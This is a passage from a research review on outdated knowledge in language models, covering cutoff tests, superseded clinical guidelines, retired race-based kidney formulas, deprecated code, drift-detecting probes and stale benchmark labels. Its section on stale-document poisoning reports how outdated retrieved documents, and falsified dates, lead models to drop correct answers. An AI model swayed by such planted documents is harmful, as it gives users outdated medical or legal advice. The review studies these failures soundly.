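Cheng and colleagues' method requires the probabilities a model gives to each word, which limits it to open models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They had another model score each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score changed abruptly.

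The score for xAI's Grok-4 began to fall in November 2024, its reported cutoff. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a reported cutoff of July 2024, but its average score had already dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. The score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its reported cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have had its main training on data up to early 2023, followed by an update with less data. Their results make this doubtful. At least a dozen models from nine developers had their first drop in score in February 2023, and the developers are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that all the developers use may have changed. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer more often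 after the first drop, so caution may explain some of the lost points.

The latest models look better on this measure. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public that month. They fitted a line to each model's monthly accuracy that starts high, declines and then stays low, and recorded the month when the line reached its low level.

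| Model | Reported cutoff | Accuracy reached its low level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |

The last column gives the date when each model's accuracy stopped falling. None of these dates is earlier than the model's reported cutoff, though Google gives an earlier cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in some subjects. But Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025, eight months before its reported cutoff, so it was less accurate about the final months than the cutoff date suggests.

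These results also don't show that the gap reported in *Dated Data* has closed. Li and colleagues tested how late a model's knowledge extends, but did not test current facts against the outdated ones they replaced. A model could know about events in June 2026 and still be more familiar with the 2019 version of many Wikipedia articles.

### Successive clinical guidelines

Medical societies publish their advice in dated versions, so old answers can be tested directly against new ones. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from such guidelines. They collected 23,195 candidate articles from a public medical archive and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. A model then extracted points where the older and newer versions disagreed, and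 a second model checked those points.

This produced 721 questions. Each has five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know". The researchers asked every question with the options in three different orders and gave the models no search tools. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong option | Don't know | Invalid |
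|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated medical recommendation about five times as often as the two other wrong options combined, whereas with random guessing it would have chosen it half as often as those two. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the outdated option less than twice as often as the other two combined, so more of its errors look like guesses.

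GPT-5 still preferred the current recommendation by a wide margin, which we would not expect from the example of the 900 pages. The questions named the year of the current guideline, which may have helped. Old guidelines may also not outnumber new ones by nine to one, and a new version often says what it replaces. Guan and colleagues did not count how often each recommendation appears in the models' training data, so these explanations are untested.

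Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, but it declined roughly linearly instead of dropping at each model's reported cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in training data because they have had more time to accumulate citations. That fits the 900-page calculation, but the evidence is weak. The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, with an average of 38 questions per year, so a modest drop at the cutoff could go undetected. The trials behind a new recommendation may also be published before the guideline, so a model can sometimes answer correctly without having seen it.

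The models did much worse when a question named the year of the older guideline and asked what it had recommended. Their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines, so a model that correctly answers 70% of questions about current recommendations would correctly answer only 18% to 38% of questions about past ones. This matters to a doctor or researcher who wants to know whether the treatment in an old patient record was standard at the time.

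Guan and colleagues think the models may have forgotten the older advice during training. But the models often chose that advice when it was wrong, so they had not forgotten all of it. They may instead have failed to learn which dates go with which recommendations. A model that has learned both versions but doesn't use the year in the question will tend to give the same answer for every year.

In a further experiment that supports this, researchers asked models whether an old and a new recommendation were correct for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. In 12.7% it judged the new recommendation correct for every year, including those before the guideline existed, and in 78.2% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. The test is strict, however, because each case requires 54 answers. If one wrong answer were enough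 to break the pattern, a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would switch correctly in only about a third of cases.

### Retired race-based formulas

Some outdated medical text also treats racial groups differently. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a low value suggests kidney disease. A widely used formula from 2009, which *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* sets out, is

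$$\text{eGFR}=141\times\min\!\Big(\frac{c}{\kappa},1\Big)^{\alpha}\times\max\!\Big(\frac{c}{\kappa},1\Big)^{-1.209}\times0.993^{\text{age}}\times1.018\,[\text{if female}]\times1.159\,[\text{if Black}]$$

Here $c$ is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and $\alpha$ is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The 2021 version drops the last factor and adjusts the other numbers slightly.

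For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 63 if he is Black and 54 if he is not. The 2021 formula gives 58 in both cases. Doctors generally diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so a Black patient who meets the threshold under the new formula could go undiagnosed under the old one.

Lung medicine later made a similar change. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, in 2023 its European and American professional societies endorsed equations that do not include race.

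Omiye, Lester and colleagues first showed that chatbots repeat the retired formulas in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023). Between May and August 2023, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, repeating each question five times, and two doctors reviewed every answer. All four chatbots gave race-based answers about kidney or lung function in at least some runs. Both OpenAI models brought race into the kidney calculation even when the question did not mention it, and some answers justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned race.

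Outdated text alone doesn't explain every error in that study. All four chatbots also said that skin thickness differs between Black and white people, which is a myth rather than a retired standard. The kidney formula is a clearer case of outdated text, since it was official guidance for years and appeared in reference works and calculators. Critics have to quote the formula, so the number of pages containing it can keep growing after its retirement. A blocklist or toxicity classifier is unlikely to remove those pages, because their language is clinical.

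*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports a later test that put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The model's answers on lung capacity contained no inappropriate race-based content, but reviewers still found some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the effect. The researchers gave three models the age, sex, creatinine level and race of 20,000 simulated patients and asked for each patient's eGFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula to the answers, which gave a multiplier for Black patients.

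| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| 2021 formula | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier nearly matches the retired one, which suggests that the model had learned the old adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was higher, so copying the 2009 formula can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost no adjustment, so a developer can produce a model without it, but this result doesn't show how Google did so. All three models also adjusted for race when they estimated lung function. GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity were 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women, and 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for white men.

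Han and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and stated the patient's race in every prompt, which may have encouraged the models to use it. A more recent audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), reports that current commercial models appear to assess pain differently from those of 2023. It did not test the kidney or lung formulas, so it doesn't show whether current models still use them.

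Deciding which formula is right is also harder than deciding which is newer. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. It also finds that the new lung equations, which average across groups, in effect attribute 62% of the gap between Black and white Americans to social conditions. Some researchers warn that removing race from a calculator could widen disparities. A developer can reasonably treat the 2009 kidney formula as outdated, but some other calculators have no settled replacement for a model to learn.

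### Withdrawn software functions

Programmers build software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers want to replace a function, they first mark it as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it, and often remove it later. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites one study in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of uses of deprecated functions, and another in which 37.4% of the functions that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. A model trained on public code learns from all the programs that still use the old functions.

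Running generated code doesn't always reveal an outdated function, because a deprecated function still works until the maintainers remove it. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) therefore scored programs in two ways, on tasks where both a current function and a deprecated but working one were available. The lenient score accepted either function, and the strict score accepted only the current one. The best of the specially adapted models scored 26.8% on the strict measure and about five points more on the lenient one. The difference comes from programs that worked but used a deprecated function, a problem that a developer who only ran the code would have missed. Most of the model's failures had other causes.

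## Whether models notice that information is out of date

A language model usually states an outdated fact as fluently as a current one. A developer could catch the error if the model's internal state indicated that the fact had probably changed. The developer could also prevent the error by fetching a newer document when the user asks a question.

### A signal in the hidden states

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer uses. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, searched these numbers for a sign that a fact had changed since the model's training data ended. They turned 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when each fact was true, into 3,511 questions, each about a particular year from 2010 to 2026. The facts covered who heads a government, coaches a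 team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. A fact counted as changed for a given model if the answer at the model's training cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ as the model begins its answer and leaves the model itself unchanged:

$$\hat y=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight in $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability that the fact has changed. All the questions about a given fact went into the same set, either training or test, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising which facts had changed.

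The researchers used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported earlier for pneumonia detectors, to measure how reliably the probe scored changed facts above unchanged ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 across six models, but it could have relied on the year in the question, since most questions about changed facts concerned recent years. When the researchers trained and tested the probe only on years after each model's cutoff, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93.

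Eleven methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or likely correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.56 on the same questions. Models are often confident when they are out of date. For posts whose holder had changed since the cutoff, models sometimes named someone who had left even earlier. They were more confident in 31% of those answers than in their own median correct answer.

A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe is probably picking up something closer to a forecast. One possibility is how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a score that uses only a fact's history:

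$$s=1-e^{-\rho(t-\tau)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff $\tau$, and $t$ is the year in the question. For a post that changed hands every four years and a question about two years after the cutoff, the score is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 0.39. This score had an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence-based methods, while the probe reached 0.905 on the same questions. The probe also reached 0.777 on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the history score is no better than chance. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond the rate of change, perhaps including how long the current holder has served.

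In another test, pairs of models answered the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that the signal reflects what each model has learned. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

### Choosing which answers to check

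The probe can help a system choose which answers to look up, though it can't supply a new answer. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20% of its answers.

| How the system chooses answers to check | Changed facts it catches |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| A probe trained to detect correct answers | 29% |
| The model's uncertainty about its first token | 45% |
| The history score | 49% |
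| The drift probe | 63% |

Using the drift probe raised overall accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 73.0% for first-token uncertainty and 71.7% for random checks. Every check in the simulation returned the right answer, but a real search might return the outdated one.

The models had only two to nine billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. The probe was also weaker for facts that web text rarely mentions alongside a date, with an AUROC of 0.782 for the least-mentioned quarter and 0.945 for the most-mentioned. Many of the wrong answers about changed facts were not old answers. Of Llama 2's 1,219 wrong answers about these facts, 864 matched no recorded holder of the post, though gaps in Wikidata or failed name matching may explain some of them.

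Elbadry and colleagues argue that the models store information about whether a fact is out of date but don't use it to answer. When they removed a pattern related to this information from Llama 2's hidden states, none of its answers to 300 test questions changed. When they strengthened the pattern, the model became less likely to give the outdated name. But this pattern was nearly unrelated to the one the probe reads, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the model uses the probe's signal.

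### Outdated documents can overturn correct answers

The usual remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving the model both, but the documents may also be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals of official positions: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

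The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added a short statement of the old position, with its year, and counted an answer as "poisoned" if the model no longer gave the current position. In medicine, the outdated statement overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B, although the models were not told to trust the document. In the other three domains, it overturned 15% to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's.

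When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge, the rates in medicine rose to 66% and 75%. A model that complies is arguably doing what the user asked, so the lower figures are a better measure of the models' own judgement. Developers might still include such an instruction so that a model uses newer information over its training data.

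Greater knowledge doesn't prevent models from being misled by outdated information. In a stress test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each domain correctly without a document. When given an outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to give a reliable rate.

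The same tendency to follow documents makes retrieval useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the *current* medical recommendation, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes and kept all their correct answers. Making models more sceptical of documents in general would prevent some of these corrections.

A model may follow a document even after recognising that it is outdated. When asked about each medical recommendation separately, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. But it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the label was not a reliable sign that a recommendation was out of date. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers, even though it had labelled every one of those documents superseded.

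### Search tools and revised guidelines

In a real search, a model may find both the current document and outdated ones. Guan and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on TempoMed-Bench, their set of questions about successive clinical guidelines, after giving the models two sets of biomedical research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and tools | Current guidelines | Older guidelines |
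|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 | +5.9 |

The tools helped most with questions about what an older guideline had recommended, where the models had been weakest. GPT-5 gained the most on those questions but still answered only 52% of them correctly. Results for current guidelines were mixed, and with 721 questions, changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned other documents, and the researchers attribute the wrong answer to conflicts among the documents.

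Even when given a new guideline, models can also fail to apply it fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct and fully applied the revision.

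| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Outdated advice accounts for only a small part of this gap. Qwen3-4B failed to apply the revision fully in 41.5% of cases, but only 5.9% of its responses retained outdated content. Leaving out a detail or condition was a common error, and longer recommendations were harder to apply in full. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses, and of the 144 they judged incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong. The sample included extra cases of some kinds of revision, so these proportions may not hold for the whole test.

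Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new evidence over conflicting older guidance. This cut outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but had no clear effect on how often the model fully applied the revision. Outdated advice was much less of a problem here than in the poisoning experiments, perhaps because these models had the new evidence as well as the old recommendation.

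### Ranking by recency

Search systems often choose documents by their similarity to the question, which gives them little reason to prefer the current version of a fact. As Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, points out, a question about which team someone plays for now matches every statement about that person's teams. One remedy is to favour newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that averages a document's similarity to the question, $S$, and its recency, $R$, then adds a small bonus:

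$$\text{score}=\frac{S+R}{2}+\frac{W}{10}$$

For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. $W$ is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one position superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

With correct dates, the rule cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but 53% to 61% of answers were still poisoned. The weighting may explain the modest improvement. If a collection runs from 2000 to 2025, a document from 2024 gains only 0.08 over one from 2020, so the older document still ranks above it if its similarity to the question is more than 0.16 higher. In a simpler and more idealised test, a recency rule eliminated poisoning.

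The scoring rule made little difference when documents had no dates, and it never chose the current document when the dates were wrong. Wrong dates can also mislead language models that rank documents. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. The models consistently favoured passages with newer dates, moving some by up to 95 places. A website that changes the date on an old page without checking its content could gain the same advantage.

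Even a correct publication date doesn't show whether advice still applies. A 2018 guideline may still be in force, while a 2024 article may repeat advice that was withdrawn in 2015. The newest document is also the wrong choice when the question is about the past.

### Stating when a document stops applying

A better label would give the date when a document's advice stopped applying. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old evidence with a "current" date from before the reversal and with one from after it. The score is how often a model gave the old answer with the earlier date, minus how often it did so with the later one. A perfect score is 1, and a model that gives the old answer equally often for both dates scores 0.

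| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that large models can use information about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model given only the dates must have learned in training when the position changed, while a model given the end of validity only has to compare two dates. The result therefore supports labelling documents, but it doesn't show that models would infer the same information without labels.

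Someone has to create and maintain those labels. An official source may record that a law was overruled or a software function withdrawn, but most web pages have no such record. A single end date may also be too crude for a long document, because a new guideline can leave much of the old advice in force. Of the 1,709 guideline revisions in ChronoEvo, only 73 were outright replacements, while 541 were additions.

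For simple facts, a system can instead retire the old version when a new one arrives. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the system had to commit to an answer. A fixed replacement rule eliminated these errors. Without it, average accuracy on four tests of changing facts fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

Murshed's results also suggest that outdated versions of a fact reduce accuracy even when they are not the top result. Two methods of managing an AI agent's memory returned the same statement first for every test question, but when the statements carried no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. One method kept every version of a fact, so the model probably saw outdated statements further down the list.

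A replacement rule works only if the system can match statements about the same fact. When Murshed removed a wording cue that helped systems do this, they became much worse at returning current facts. Identifying the people and organisations involved, both when storing facts and when searching for them, recovered most of the loss. Deleting old versions would also prevent the system from answering questions about the past, so it is safer to keep them with dates and exclude them only when answering questions about the present.

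### Retraining and editing facts

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help even without search. But a newer crawl still contains many old pages and few about the latest changes, so a retrained model may remain weak on those changes. Full retraining is also too expensive to repeat every time facts change, according to *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025).

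Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this drawback by changing only what a model stores about particular facts. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared several methods on real changes from January 2024 to October 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023.

| Method | Single new facts | Facts from before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
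| No update | 11.3 | 45.9 |
| ROME (edits weights directly) | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| MEMIT (edits weights directly) | 8.0 | 25.2 |
| WISE (stores edited weights separately) | 11.1 | 46.8 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 71.2 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 80.3 | 10.8 |
| Chronos (time-aware retrieval) | 92.4 | 50.5 |

None of the three editing methods improved the model's knowledge of new facts, and two of them damaged what it already knew. Each edit changes weights that the model also uses for other facts, so later edits can overwrite both its original knowledge and earlier updates. Thede and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, using more than 500,000 questions based on changes to Wikidata. Direct editing broke the models within a few hundred updates, and WISE's benefit had disappeared by 10,000 updates.

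Fine-tuning with LoRA held up better, but it also began to erase older knowledge. Thede and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the weights that LoRA added in successive rounds of training. The blended version was worse at first but overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 updates.

Ordinary retrieval handled new facts well but made the model much worse on older ones, probably because it supplied recent facts for questions about earlier years. Liu and colleagues' method, Chronos, ranks documents higher if they are close to the date in the question, places them on a timeline, and prompts the model to recall relevant older events. In a test with GPT-4o, removing the recall step cut accuracy on older facts from 64.0% to 6.3%, while removing the date-based ranking cut it only to 62.2%. Chronos therefore depends on the model having learned the older facts correctly.

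Retrieval also worked poorly when a question required combining two changed facts. In Thede and colleagues' tests, it found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Answering with retrieval took up to twice as long, whereas LoRA added no such delay.

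## Test sets that are themselves outdated or wrong

Developers compare models on a benchmark, a public test set that many teams share, and continue with whichever scores highest. Curators choose filters the same way, and *BenchMarker* (2026) notes that researchers also use benchmark rankings to select checkpoints for further training. If some of the test's labels are wrong, this process can reward a model for giving wrong answers.

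Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in a test, $a$ the share of correct labels that a model matches, and $m$ the share of wrong labels that it matches. Then

$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

Suppose 100 of a test set's 1,000 labels are wrong. Model A gives the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right, and never matches a wrong label, so it scores 81%. Model B gives the true answer to 88% of the correctly labelled questions but matches 60 of the 100 wrong labels, so it scores 85.2%. A developer who looked only at the scores would choose Model B, even though its true accuracy is at most 83.2%. Random labelling errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, but errors with a pattern, such as outdated answers, can change how models rank because a model can learn the pattern.

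In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and used the pattern of answers to find items that were probably mislabelled. One high-scoring model was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers to help steer the chatbot's post-training. On the benchmarks where models choose the better answer, it agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on some of the benchmark examples, since its 40 million training pairs came from public datasets, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Land and Bikel also traced some wrong labels to older benchmarks, whose mistakes later developers had copied along with the questions.

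### Answers that were once correct

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how outdated five benchmarks of factual questions had become. A language model first selected the time-sensitive questions, those whose answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program searched the web for the current answers. Eight models answered the same questions, and a language model judged which answers matched.

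For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the benchmark's answer, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. The notation $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ means 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With $n$ time-sensitive questions, the three measures are

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[y_i\neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

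$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=y_i^*]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i=y_i]\big)$$

The first measure is the share of answers that are out of date. The second is the share of questions on which the benchmark marks a model wrong for giving a current answer. The third is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the benchmark.

SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, but the answer is now India. This question adds to the drift score regardless of how a model answers it. Answering "India" is marked wrong, which raises the model's misleading rate and alignment gap, while answering "China" is marked correct and lowers the gap.

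The table gives the results in percent. The misleading rates are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate on every benchmark except SelfAware.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, among those | Misleading rate, among those | Outdated, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
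| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 | 7.2 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 3.2 |

The headline range of 24% to 64% covers only time-sensitive questions. A peer reviewer calculated the last column, which shows the penalty on the whole test, and argued that it was more important. Jiang and colleagues replied that it understates the harm, because their measures were meant to describe errors within the affected questions. Both figures are useful, but a developer comparing total scores needs the whole-test figure. The largest penalty in the study, for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, is about 4.5 points on the whole test.

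The two extreme drift scores are also doubtful. The published results imply that GPT-4o-mini's answer matched both the benchmark and the current fact on 60.7% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, so at most about 39% of those answers can be outdated. On Natural Questions, its answer matched the benchmark but not the current fact 35% of the time, so at least 35% must be outdated. Both extreme scores equal, to two decimal places, the accuracy the study reports for Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

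The automatic fact-finding was about 90% accurate on a sample of 105 questions. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the benchmark's answer, so even a benchmark with no outdated answers would appear about 10% outdated. Correcting for this would lower TriviaQA's figure from 37% to about 30%.

A benchmark's age is a poor predictor of how outdated it is. In the published figures, TriviaQA, the oldest of the five, was not the most outdated, and it was about as outdated as TruthfulQA, which is five years newer. The kind of question also matters, because some facts change faster than others.

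All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and the seven open ones have at most 14 billion parameters. Newer models know more recent facts, so they may be marked wrong more often for giving current answers. Even among these eight, the old labels sometimes changed which model ranked higher. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.0% against the benchmark's labels and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1%, but against current facts Qwen led with 63.8% to Llama's 57.6%.

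Those BoolQ results come from asking the questions alone, but the benchmark also supplies a passage with each question. With the passage included, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 percentage points. The gap fell for seven of the eight models and barely moved for Llama 2. As in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, old documents drew models away from current answers. But BoolQ is designed to test reading, so a model that follows the passage is doing the task as intended, and it is a mistake to treat its score as a measure of current knowledge.

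It can also be hard to tell an outdated label from one that was always wrong. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The labeled answer is yes, while viewers can now watch free with advertisements. But the passage describes a paid version without advertisements, which suggests that a free one already existed.

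### Census and credit records

Researchers who design methods for making classifiers fairer also depend on a few old datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed articles on algorithmic fairness published up to mid-2021. The most common datasets were Adult (118 uses), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), the two most common were Adult (48 studies) and German Credit (37).

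The Adult dataset describes 48,842 people from a March 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to its source and recovered exact incomes so they could change the threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and few women or Black people earned $50,000.

| | Share of the US group earning less than $50,000 | Accuracy of a simple classifier on Adult |
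|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The classifier's measured accuracy is highest for the disadvantaged groups, but much of that comes from the choice of income threshold. Always predicting "less than $50,000" would be correct for almost nine in ten people in these groups.

Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and tested three methods for making a classifier predict high incomes equally often for different groups. The methods reduced accuracy significantly more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Hundreds of papers had used the $50,000 version, so readers could easily have concluded that fairness reduced accuracy less than it would with a more typical threshold.

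As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from a much larger census survey, covering every US state and the years 2014 to 2018. The income task alone includes data on about 1.66 million people for 2018. They used these tasks to test whether a result from one place or year held elsewhere. One method of equalising predictions lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A classifier that treated groups equally in the state where it was trained often failed to do so in another. Results varied less over time. A classifier adjusted on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but the gap between groups hardly changed.

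More recent data did not reduce the gap either. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the classifier correctly identified 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people in the 1994 data, compared with 66.5% and 51.7% in the 2018 data, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. Inflation complicates the comparison, because $50,000 was a much more ordinary income by 2018. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods, uses a lower threshold, the median income in the replacement data (about $38,000), but it also reports results on Adult.

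German Credit contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict which borrowers repaid. The bank had already turned down the applicants it distrusted, so the data can't show whether they would have repaid. The dataset's compilers also included a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank had.

*South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019) is a corrected version of a credit dataset whose original documentation contained severe coding errors. The original documentation reversed the codes for foreign workers, which made fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. It also presented a combined code for sex and marital status as if each value referred to only one sex. According to the corrected version, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex.

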